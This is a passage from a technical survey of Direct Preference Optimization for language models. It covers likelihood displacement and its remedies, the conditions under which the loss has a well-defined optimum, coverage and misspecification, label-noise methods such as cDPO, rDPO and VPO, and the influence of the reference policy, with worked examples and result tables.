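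The results of Pipano and colleagues show both a harmless decline in the preferred log-probability and an apparently harmful one in the same run. After one epoch, many of the preferred summaries had become much less likely, yet GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's in 51.8% of comparisons. A fall in the preferred log-probability is therefore not in itself a sign of a worse model. The trained model's win rate then fell to 45.0% after two epochs and 34.7% after four, while the preferred responses became even less likely. However, so many other things change over four epochs that the run cannot show whether displacement caused the loss of quality.

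### Raising the preferred response directly

The simplest remedy is to add an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response, $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$. The combined gradient then pushes up the log-probability of the preferred response with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\theta) + \alpha$. Whether this prevents a decline depends on $\alpha$. Cho and colleagues point out that with the common choices of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the added term's weight is always at least ten times DPO's. The added weight also stays constant while DPO's shrinks, so training turns into supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

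That happened in their 100-epoch run, where the probability of the preferred responses approached 100% and the policy moved far from the reference. In their main experiments, the model trained with the combined loss scored higher than the one trained with plain DPO on IFEval, a test of following instructions (26.0 against 25.3), but lower on GSM8K's mathematics problems (26.9 against 27.5). They ran each setting once, so differences this small may be due to chance.

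DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed, intervenes only when the preferred response drops below its reference probability. It subtracts a penalty from beta times the margin:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta m_\theta - \lambda\beta\,\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right)$$

In the example where the preferred response's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the rejected one's falls to 0.001, a $\lambda$ of 5 gives a loss of 0.671. This is higher than DPO's 0.517 but lower than the starting value of 0.693, so the loss still favours the change. With a $\lambda$ of 10, the loss would rise to 0.856. No fixed $\lambda$ rules out displacement, because the rejected response's probability can always fall far enough to offset the penalty.

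DPO-Positive has the advantage that researchers other than its inventors have tested it. In the 100-epoch run, Cho and colleagues found that it raised the probability of the preferred responses and stayed close to the reference policy. On IFEval it scored 26.5 to DPO's 25.3 with the half-billion-parameter Qwen model, but 72.5 to DPO's 72.7 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Fodeh and colleagues found that it beat DPO on the main clinical labels for all six of their models, by between 0.05 and 1.5 points, but four of the six still performed worse than they had after supervised fine-tuning.

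Fodeh and colleagues' method, TAB-PO, applies the supervised loss only to preferred tokens whose probability is below a threshold, which they set at 0.87. This suits near-identical outputs because the model tends to be unsure of the tokens that decide whether a record is correct. TAB-PO improved all six models' scores on the main clinical labels by 1.3 to 6.6 points over supervised fine-tuning. But developers have to tune the threshold. Lowering it to 0.25 reduced one score from 80.5 to 61.6, below the 75.1 from supervised fine-tuning alone. Only Fodeh and colleagues have reported results for TAB-PO.

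### Removing pairs or limiting the push on the rejected response

The condition $g_w\cdot g_l > \|g_w\|^2$ suggests dropping pairs whose responses are too similar. This would remove some of the most dangerous updates, with little loss of useful data when a dataset has plenty of other pairs. But in tasks like JSON extraction, nearly every useful pair consists of almost identical outputs, so a strict filter would leave almost nothing to learn from. Jian and colleagues keep the pairs and add a penalty whenever $\|g_l\|$ exceeds $\|g_w\|$. If the preferred response has the longer gradient, a small step is certain to raise its probability. But penalising gradient lengths adds a lot of computation, because training has to differentiate the gradients themselves.

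Other remedies weaken the pressure to lower the rejected response's probability. Cho and colleagues' Bounded-DPO replaces that probability in the loss with a mixture, $\lambda\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability, so suppressing the rejected response can add at most 0.69 to the margin. In the example with final probabilities of 0.05 and 0.001, the loss would end marginally higher than it started, whereas DPO's loss falls.

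Cho and colleagues prove that when Bounded-DPO trains on a single pair, the preferred response keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability as long as the loss never rises. The guarantee does not extend to many pairs, because the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises. The bound also weakens the training signal from the rejected response. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, only about 1.3% of the original push on that response remains once its log-probability has fallen by 5, and the method becomes a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning. Bounded-DPO had the best scores in their comparison, 27.2 on IFEval and 30.0 on GSM8K with the smaller model, but these are single runs by its inventors.

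Mouiche and Bahi's Gate-DPO targets the squeezing effect more directly. It multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate, which depends on the geometric mean $s$ of the response's token probabilities:

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

A rejected response with a mean token probability of 0.20 has a gate of 0.99, so DPO pushes it down almost as strongly as usual. At a mean token probability of 0.05, the gate is 0.08 and the push nearly stops. The smaller effective margin also makes the scalar weight shrink more slowly, so DPO keeps pushing the preferred response up.

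They compared this with several other methods on Pythia-410M. DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term for all pairs on a schedule. IPO aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, and Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls the log-ratios towards a fixed target. The values are average changes in log-probability:

| Method | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
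| Extended supervised training, then DPO | 8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Gate-DPO preserved unrelated responses best, but Cal-DPO, which has no gate, raised the preferred responses almost as much as Gate-DPO did. The methods that avoided large declines all ended with a smaller margin than DPO. The gate also needs tuning. One variant combined it with extended supervised training and used a threshold of 0.03 instead of 0.10. On Pythia-410M, the gate in this variant hardly activated, and the preferred responses fell by 5.4. All the evidence for Gate-DPO comes from Mouiche and Bahi.

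Better likelihoods do not guarantee a better model. Fodeh and colleagues also tested Cal-DPO and IPO on their clinical labels. Cal-DPO left five of the six models worse than they were after supervised fine-tuning, and IPO lowered the scores of all six by 12 to 75 points. They were comparing these methods with their own and may have tuned them less carefully, but IPO did not collapse on their scientific task.

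Pipano and colleagues restrict the penalty for leaving the reference policy to responses in the dataset, which still leads to the same DPO loss. Each response contributes an amount proportional to $t\log t$ to the KL divergence, where $t = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for that response. The sum over all possible responses is smallest when the policy equals the reference, but $t\log t$ for a single response is smallest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. They prove that the solution to the restricted problem gives every response in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability if some response outside the dataset has at least as much reward.

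SquaredPO instead uses $(\log t)^2/2$, which is smallest at $t=1$. In the loss, this amounts to dividing beta by $t$ separately for each response, so the effective beta grows as a response becomes less likely. On the Llama model, only 4.2% of the preferred responses whose likelihood fell in the first epoch kept becoming less likely through the fourth, compared with 99.63% for DPO. The proof shows that a penalty with its minimum at $t=1$ or above is necessary to prevent displacement in this restricted problem, but not that it is sufficient, and the preferred responses still became less likely on average.

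SquaredPO also kept its quality over four epochs, but it had barely improved on the original model. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the original model's in 50.8% of comparisons after one epoch and 51.0% after four, close to the 50% expected without training. One likely reason is that it stops learning early. With beta at 0.01 and the preferred response unchanged, a pair contributes practically nothing to SquaredPO's training once the rejected response has become about 400 times less likely, whereas DPO still gives that pair a weight of 0.49. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so better settings might let it learn more. Their experiments don't show whether it can prevent displacement and still improve the model.

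## Does minimising the loss lead to one well-defined policy?

Minimising the DPO loss leads to one well-defined policy only under conditions that real preference data rarely meet. If a model can satisfy every label, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the margins grow. When labels conflict, the margins that minimise the loss can be finite, but the loss still doesn't determine the probabilities of responses that appear in no pair.

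### When the best margin is finite

Suppose many people compare the same two responses, and a share $p$ of them prefer the first. The average loss at margin $m$ is

$$-p\log\sigma(\beta m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

Its derivative is $-\beta\,(p - \sigma(\beta m))$, which is zero when the policy's predicted preference $\sigma(\beta m)$ equals $p$. The best margin is therefore

$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

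The logarithm is called the log-odds, or logit, of $p$. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that, if nothing restricts the predictions, the loss is lowest when the predicted log-odds match the true ones for every pair.

| Share preferring the first response | Best margin, beta 0.1 | Best margin, beta 1 |
|---|---|---|
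| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 10 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 29 | 2.9 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.6 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, conclude that the KL penalty constrains the policy less as preferences approach unanimity. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. Raising beta tenfold divides any finite difference in $r/\beta$ by ten, but unanimous preferences imply an infinite difference in reward, which stays infinite when divided by beta.

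People seldom all prefer the same response, but a pair with only one label can't show any disagreement. If 80% of people prefer the first response, three labels will all favour it 51% of the time, while a single label will favour it 80% of the time and the worse response 20% of the time. Whenever a pair's labels all agree, the loss for that pair alone is lowest at an infinite margin in favour of the response they chose, even if most people prefer the other one.

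A model can't always increase every margin without limit, because its parameters affect many pairs at once. For the log-linear policies discussed earlier, the loss has a minimum at finite weights only if every change to the weights that increases some margins decreases others. Conflicting labels on similar pairs can ensure this. But a language model with far more parameters than there are pairs in the dataset may be able to fit each label separately, including the wrong ones.

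Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on three responses, A, B and C, with a separate logit for each and a uniform reference policy. The labels favoured A over B, B over C and A over C. In ten repeated runs, DPO converged to always choosing A, whatever the value of beta. If the last label had favoured C over A, the labels would have formed a cycle, and the reference policy would have minimised the loss. This is because the three margins around the cycle sum to zero, and a convex loss is lowest when all three are zero.

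They also report that if a response never wins, DPO drives its probability to zero. This follows from the loss when the response appears only as the rejected one. However, the dataset they print for this test contains only A and B, so the DPO loss would not change C's logit.

RLHF's reward model has the same loss and therefore the same infinite optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, so it never fits the labels completely and its rewards stay moderate. This explanation is plausible, though they do not measure it. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves a related guarantee. If the learned rewards all lie between $-R$ and $R$, the KL divergence of the optimal RLHF policy from the reference is at most $2R/\beta$. The optimal policy must do at least as well as the reference on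 the penalised objective, so its penalty can't exceed the reward it gains over the reference, which is at most $2R$. Developers often bound the rewards by clipping or normalising them. In DPO the log-ratios are the reward, and the loss does not bound them.

### How quickly the margin grows

No run reaches an infinite margin, because the scalar weight shrinks as the margin grows. Consider plain gradient descent on one pair, and suppose the length of the difference between its two log-probability gradients, $\|g\|$, stays constant. Each step adds $\eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\|g\|^2$ to the margin. Treating the steps as continuous gives the margin after $t$ steps:

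$$\beta m + e^{\beta m} = 1 + \eta\beta^2\|g\|^2\, t$$

The exponential soon dominates, so the margin grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. If the weight takes 100 steps to fall to 0.01, it takes nearly 1,000 to fall to 0.001. With beta at 0.1, the margin rises from 46 to 69 between those two points.

This slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which partly offsets the slowdown because its rescaling makes the steps shrink more slowly than the gradient.

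When there is no finite minimum, the final policy depends on when training stops. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) gives the growing margin as one reason DPO often becomes unstable over several epochs and needs early stopping.

### A finite target for every pair

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) to remove the infinite target. Instead of a reward, IPO maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one drawn from the policy $\mu$ that produced the dataset:

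$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu}\big[p^*(y\succ y')\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty keeps its force even when preferences are unanimous. The corresponding loss for one labelled pair is

$$\left(m_\theta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With beta at 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5. If a share $p$ of labels favours the first response, the best margin is $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$, which is 2.3 at the same beta when $p$ is 73%. If people unanimously prefer one of two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, IPO's best policy chooses the preferred one 62% of the time with beta at 1 and 99% of the time with beta at 0.1. DPO's best policy would choose it every time at either setting.

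Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has exactly one optimal policy, and no other local minima, under two assumptions. The policy that produced the data must have the same set of possible responses as the reference policy, and the trained policy must be able to represent any distribution over those responses. The loss is then a quadratic function of the responses' logits. The only change to the logits that leaves the loss constant is adding the same amount to each one, which does not alter the policy.

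A drawback of the finite target is that a pair can have zero IPO loss while the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out. If the reference policy makes the rejected response $e^{20}$ times as likely as the preferred one, a margin of 5 reduces this factor only to $e^{15}$. The slope of IPO's squared loss also has no upper limit, whereas the slope of DPO's loss never exceeds beta.

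### Responses outside the pairs

Even a finite target fixes only the ratio between two probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticises both IPO and DPO for this.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) use this to argue for PPO. Their Theorem 4.1 states that every policy PPO can find from a preference dataset also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find some of the policies that minimise it.

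The first half of the proof follows from DPO's derivation. PPO's ideal policy for a learned reward $r$ satisfies $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The policy's DPO loss therefore equals the reward model's loss, which is already as low as possible. No other policy can have a lower DPO loss, because its log-ratios would then form a reward function that fits the data better than $r$.

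For the second half, Xu and colleagues use three responses and a dataset with one pair, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$:

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives the first two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$. The loss is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a > 0$, so a policy can minimise it while giving 90% of the probability to $y_3$, a response that nobody has rated. PPO's ideal policy multiplies the reference probabilities, so it has to leave $y_3$ at its reference probability of zero.

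The counterexample depends on that zero probability, but an ordinary language model gives every possible response some probability, however small. Song and colleagues also object that such constructions rely on unanimous preferences and on arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward.

If every response has positive probability under both policies, the two sets of solutions are the same. Any such policy $\pi$ is the ideal RLHF policy for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and this reward fits the labels as well as $\pi$ does. For example, if the reference probabilities of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and $\beta$ is 0.1, PPO will make $y_3$ nine times as likely as $y_1$ when the reward model scores it 0.37 points higher. A reward model trained without any ratings of $y_3$ could easily make an error of that size.

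The data don't determine a unique solution. If 73% of labels favour $y_1$ over $y_2$, the loss is lowest when $y_1$ is about 21,000 times as likely as $y_2$, whether a third response, $y_3$, has a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example for IPO, in which the reference policy is uniform over three responses, the dataset compares only two of them, and infinitely many policies minimise the loss.

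Which of these policies PPO reaches depends on the KL penalty and on how the reward model generalises to new responses, whereas the policy DPO reaches depends on where training starts and on how the parameters link different responses. With a separate logit for each response and the reference probabilities above, the probability of $y_3$ would fall from 10% to 0.15% by the time the margin reached 10. With shared parameters it could instead rise, as in the cases of likelihood displacement described earlier.

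Xu and colleagues observed such a rise in a test with eight prompts and eight possible responses. They trained a neural network on a dataset that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overvalued some unseen responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low. The problem can therefore occur without a zero in the reference policy, though this toy example does not establish how common it is in language models.

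### What coverage guarantees

Reinforcement learning researchers use the term coverage for how well a dataset represents the responses a policy might produce. Song and colleagues assume that the reference policy generated the pairs, and define global coverage as

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ the model can represent and every } x, y$$

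They then suppose that DPO's implied reward has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on responses from the reference policy. If global coverage also holds, DPO's policy falls short of the best possible value of the penalised reward objective by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

Without global coverage, a tiny reward error can make the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite. The proof again uses three responses, the third of which has zero probability under the reference policy. Starting from the optimal policy, lowering the implied reward of the first two responses by 0.01 with beta at 0.1 multiplies their probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.905. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third response, so the divergence is infinite.

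Positive reference probabilities rule out this infinite penalty but do not make the guarantee useful. A uniform reference policy over three responses gives $C=3$, but a specific 100-token response in real text might have a reference probability of $10^{-30}$. If the model can learn to produce that response reliably, $C$ is about $10^{30}$, and the reward error would have to be extremely small for the bound to be informative.

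RLHF has a weaker requirement. Bounded rewards keep the KL divergence of its policy from the reference policy below $2R/\beta$, so the reference policy needs to cover only policies within that distance. RLHF's guarantee is never worse than DPO's and can be much better. But Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio of probabilities can be exponentially large even within this distance, so RLHF's guarantee may also be weak in practice.

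Their remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), adds the missing penalty to DPO. It samples unlabelled responses from the current policy and uses them to estimate $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Among policies with the same DPO loss, the one closest to the reference has the lowest combined objective. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Reddit summaries with three random seeds. DPO had an average KL divergence of 69 and a win rate of 44.4%, while HyPO had a divergence of 49 and a win rate of 50.5%, with GPT-4 as judge.

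HyPO restores only some of the properties that DPO lacks. The KL divergence remains finite when the rejected response's probability reaches zero, so with a small $\lambda$ the margin that minimises the loss can still be infinite. Estimating the penalty from samples also brings back some noise.

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, avoid sampling by conserving the pair's total probability. In its basic form, their penalty is

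$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2$$

In their example, the reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the only label favours B over A. With the penalty, the best policy's probabilities approach 0, 0.7 and 0.3, so C keeps its original probability. If there were several unseen responses, the penalty would fix their total probability but not how it is divided among them. For real text, Im and colleagues replace each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The penalty is then less sensitive to response length but no longer conserves total probability exactly.

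Another option is to change the divergence that keeps the policy near the reference. Adding half the chi-squared divergence, $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-1\big)^2$, to the KL divergence changes the relationship between the reward and the optimal policy to

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right) + c(x)$$

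where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt and cancels within a pair. The matching loss uses the whole bracket where DPO uses the log-ratio. Suppose the implied rewards of any two responses to a prompt differ by at most $R$. With the KL divergence alone, a response can become up to $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With the added term, the limit is $1+R/\beta$. For $R=1$ and beta at 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. This is a much stronger restriction on rare responses, but it depends on the rewards being bounded. The loss does not ensure that, because the logarithm for a rejected response can still fall forever.

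### When no policy fits the preferences

The loss can also have a unique, finite minimum that is a bad policy. DPO's derivation assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, ask what happens when it can't, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They show that DPO then chooses the policy that minimises

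$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{ij}\,\|\,p_{ij}\big)$$

where $p^*_{ij}$ is the true probability that people prefer response $i$ to response $j$, $p_{ij}$ is the policy's prediction, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of times the pair appears in the data. If the policy can match every preference, the counts don't affect the solution. Otherwise they decide which errors matter most.

Their example has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and a uniform reference policy. The model has a single parameter $\theta$, and the responses' probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It can therefore favour the first response over the third only by making the second, which is the best, less likely. Solving the example with beta at 1 gives these policies:

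| Policy | First (reward 1) | Second (reward 2) | Third (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, each pair equally common | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO, first-third pair ten times as common | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

When the pair of the first and third responses is more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the other pairs, DPO lowers the probability of the best response. The reference policy covers all three responses well, with $C=3$, so Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient. This does not contradict Song and colleagues' theorem, which also assumes a small reward error that the model cannot achieve here.

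A one-parameter policy is an extreme case, and the general analysis applies when beta is large enough to keep the policy near the reference. Language models are much more flexible, but they still have far fewer parameters than possible responses. The example shows that the solution itself can depend on the mix of preference pairs, in which case longer training or more data of the same kind will not remove the sensitivity.

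Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds a trainable number $\delta$ to the implied reward of each response in the dataset. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes in the reward that would not alter the RLHF solution. They prove that with a large enough beta and unlimited data, AuxDPO comes arbitrarily close to that solution. In practice, each preference pair adds two of these numbers, so if the penalty is too weak, they could fit the preference labels by themselves and leave the policy with little to learn.

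Training Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. The gain from AuxDPO is large, but it does not establish that misspecification limited DPO's accuracy.

A larger model won't help if the preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. The log-odds are about 1 in each case, so a model based on rewards must predict log-odds of about 2 for A against C, or 88%. If the true figure is 80%, no assignment of rewards can match all three preferences, even though the majority preferences consistently rank A first and C last. Wills and colleagues measure such mismatches across all sets of three responses. They prove that, if the log-odds and predictions are bounded, the mismatch sets a minimum for DPO's excess loss that applies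 at any model size. RLHF's usual reward model has the same limitation.

Wills and colleagues also show that a policy can order pairs of responses well without reaching a minimum of the loss. They define accuracy as how often training has moved the ratio of two responses' probabilities towards the one people prefer. If the loss is within $\Delta$ of the lowest value that any predictor could achieve, accuracy is within $\sqrt{2\Delta}$ of the best possible. An excess loss of 0.005 leaves accuracy at most 10 percentage points below the best possible. The guarantee covers only the relative order of responses like those in the dataset, not the quality of what the model writes.

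### What mislabelled pairs do

A mislabelled pair gains influence as the model learns. Suppose the model has learned from similar pairs to favour the better response by a margin of 30, and beta is 0.1. A correctly labelled pair then has a weight of 0.05, while the same pair with its label reversed has a weight of 0.95, so one wrong label affects the margin about as much as 20 correct ones.

The result depends on whether the model can distinguish the mislabelled pair from the others. If it treats them all alike and 5% of the labels are wrong, the loss is lowest at a margin of 29, whereas with unanimous labels it would keep falling as the margin grew. If the model can memorise the mislabelled pair, that pair's margin can grow without limit in the wrong direction.

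Random labelling errors weaken a preference but reverse it only if more than half the labels are flipped. If each label has a probability $\epsilon$ of being flipped, a true preference share $p$ becomes $p(1-\epsilon) + (1-p)\epsilon$. With a 10% error rate, a 73% share becomes 68%, and the margin that minimises the loss falls from about 10 to 8 when beta is 0.1.

Label smoothing builds this doubt into the loss. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats each label as correct with probability $1-\epsilon$:

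$$-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m_\theta) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$$

The best margin for a single label is now $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this is 22 when $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and 8.5 when $\epsilon$ is 0.3. The margin is finite whether or not the label is correct. However, cDPO assumes the same error rate for every pair, so it also weakens the preferences learned from correctly labelled pairs.

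Robust DPO (rDPO), from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), tries to recover the loss that correct labels would have given:

$$\frac{-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m_\theta) + \epsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

If labels flip at random, at a known rate that is the same for every pair, the rDPO loss averaged over the flips equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct labels. rDPO therefore removes the bias that label errors cause, but it does not give the margin a finite target. For one recorded label, the weight on the gradient stays above $\epsilon/(1-2\epsilon)$ however large the margin grows. With $\epsilon$ at 0.3, the weight starts at 1.25 and never drops below 0.75, so the loss on a pair that the model can memorise falls without limit.

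Cho, Park and Lee's method, vote-based preference optimisation (VPO), estimates the doubt separately for each pair. If the two responses received $v_1$ and $v_2$ votes, the target probability for the first is

$$\hat p = \frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that acts like $c$ extra votes for each response. With $c=1$, a vote of 101 to 9 gives 91%, and 15 to 14 gives 52%. A single vote gives 67%, so the target margin is finite even then. As votes accumulate, the estimate approaches the true share, provided that the voters are independent and represent the people the model should serve. The votes in their main dataset come from Reddit comments, where people vote on each comment separately and may never see the other one, so this assumption is doubtful.

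They put $\hat p$ into the DPO loss (VDPO) and also used it to scale IPO's target margin (VIPO). The table gives win rates against the SFT model on Reddit posts and on general instructions from AlpacaFarm, with standard errors of 1.4 to 2.3 points:

| Method | Pythia-2.8B, Reddit | Pythia-2.8B, AlpacaFarm | LLaMA-7B, Reddit | LLaMA-7B, AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.9% | 55.9% | 42.1% | 32.7% |
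| cDPO, 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.6% | 42.3% | 35.0% |
| cDPO, 0.3 | 50.6% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| rDPO, 0.1 | 50.4% | 51.1% | 36.5% | 28.1% |
| rDPO, 0.3 | 50.2% | 49.9% | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| IPO | 50.9% | 56.4% | 48.8% | 51.9% |
| VDPO | 53.4% | 57.1% | 51.8% | 55.4% |
| VIPO | 54.8% | 56.5% | 49.6% | 51.7% |

On Pythia, DPO did about as well as the vote-based methods, and neither cDPO nor rDPO improved on it. On LLaMA, DPO and rDPO made the model clearly worse than its starting point, while IPO, the vote-based methods and the stronger form of cDPO mostly avoided this. This fits the theory, since DPO and rDPO are the methods without a finite target for a single label. But after adjustment for answer length, none of the methods beat the SFT model on LLaMA. Cho, Park and Lee did not flip labels deliberately, so their results show how the methods perform when Reddit users disagree, but not how much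 a given rate of mislabelling lowers quality.

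## How much depends on the reference policy and on where the pairs came from?

DPO is sensitive to both the reference policy and the source of the pairs. The reference policy affects how strongly DPO weights each pair and which policy training produces. Pairs written by people or other models can leave the policy's own mistakes uncorrected. Sampling new pairs from the current policy usually helps, but over many rounds it can make the policy cycle between answers or settle on a single one.

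### What the reference policy does

Most DPO runs use the same SFT model to initialise the policy and to serve as the reference. The initialisation determines what the policy can already write and which of the many policies that fit the labels training is likely to reach. Because the policy and the reference start out identical, the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ starts at zero for every response. The reference also shapes the solution, because a response with very low probability under the reference needs a high reward to become common.

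Developers can separate these roles by starting from one model and measuring change against another, but the margins then no longer start at zero. With beta at 0.1, if the starting policy's log-probability gap in favour of the preferred response is 30 larger than the reference's, the pair's weight starts at only 0.05, so the pair has little influence from the first step. If the gap is 30 smaller, the weight starts at 0.95.

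### When the reference favours the rejected response

DPO, like IPO, can satisfy a pair without making the preferred response the more likely one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* shows why by splitting the margin into a part that training can change and a part that it can't:

$$m_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} + c, \qquad c = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}$$

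The constant $c$ is positive when the reference favours the rejected response, and the policy reverses that ranking only once the margin exceeds $c$. A value of 40 is not extreme for real text. If each token has a log-probability of about −1, a preferred response that is 40 tokens longer than the rejected one produces it through length alone. With beta at 0.1, training on such a pair looks like this:

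| Margin | Loss | Weight | How many times likelier the rejected response is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | $2.4\times10^{17}$ |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 | $1.1\times10^{13}$ |
| 30 | 0.049 | 0.05 | 22,000 |
| 40 | 0.018 | 0.02 | 1 |

When the margin reaches 30, the loss has fallen by 93% and the pair has almost stopped contributing to the gradient, but the policy is still far more likely to write the rejected response.

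Disagreement between raters makes a reversal even less likely, because the best margin is then finite. A perfectly trained policy reverses the ranking only if that margin exceeds $c$. With beta at 0.1, this requires more than 98% of people to prefer $y_w$ if $c$ is 40, and more than 88% if $c$ is 20. RLHF has the same limit because its ideal solution is the same.

Finished models rank responses much less accurately than this limit allows. On validation pairs from AlpacaFarm, Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B gave the preferred response the higher probability only 42% of the time, or 53% to 54% after adjusting for length. Perfect training would give 97% to 99% at the median of the beta values considered. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, did no better, at 40%, or 53% after adjusting for length.

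The ideal figures are probably too high, because the calculation treats a unanimous panel of raters as proof that everyone agrees, however small the panel. A policy can also rank answers poorly and still write good ones. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while a policy was close to its reference, but moved in opposite directions once it was far away. Even so, the measurements show that a low DPO loss is weak evidence that the policy now ranks the better answer higher.

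### Changing the reference on SafeRLHF

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of the reference on SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels each pair separately for helpfulness and safety. They treated the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They first ran DPO on Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They then fine-tuned this model further on safe responses from SafeRLHF and ran DPO again, using the new model as both starting point and reference.

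In the table, helpfulness is a reward model's score relative to Beaver, the model officially released for this dataset:

| Training | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca model before preference training | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after further tuning on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
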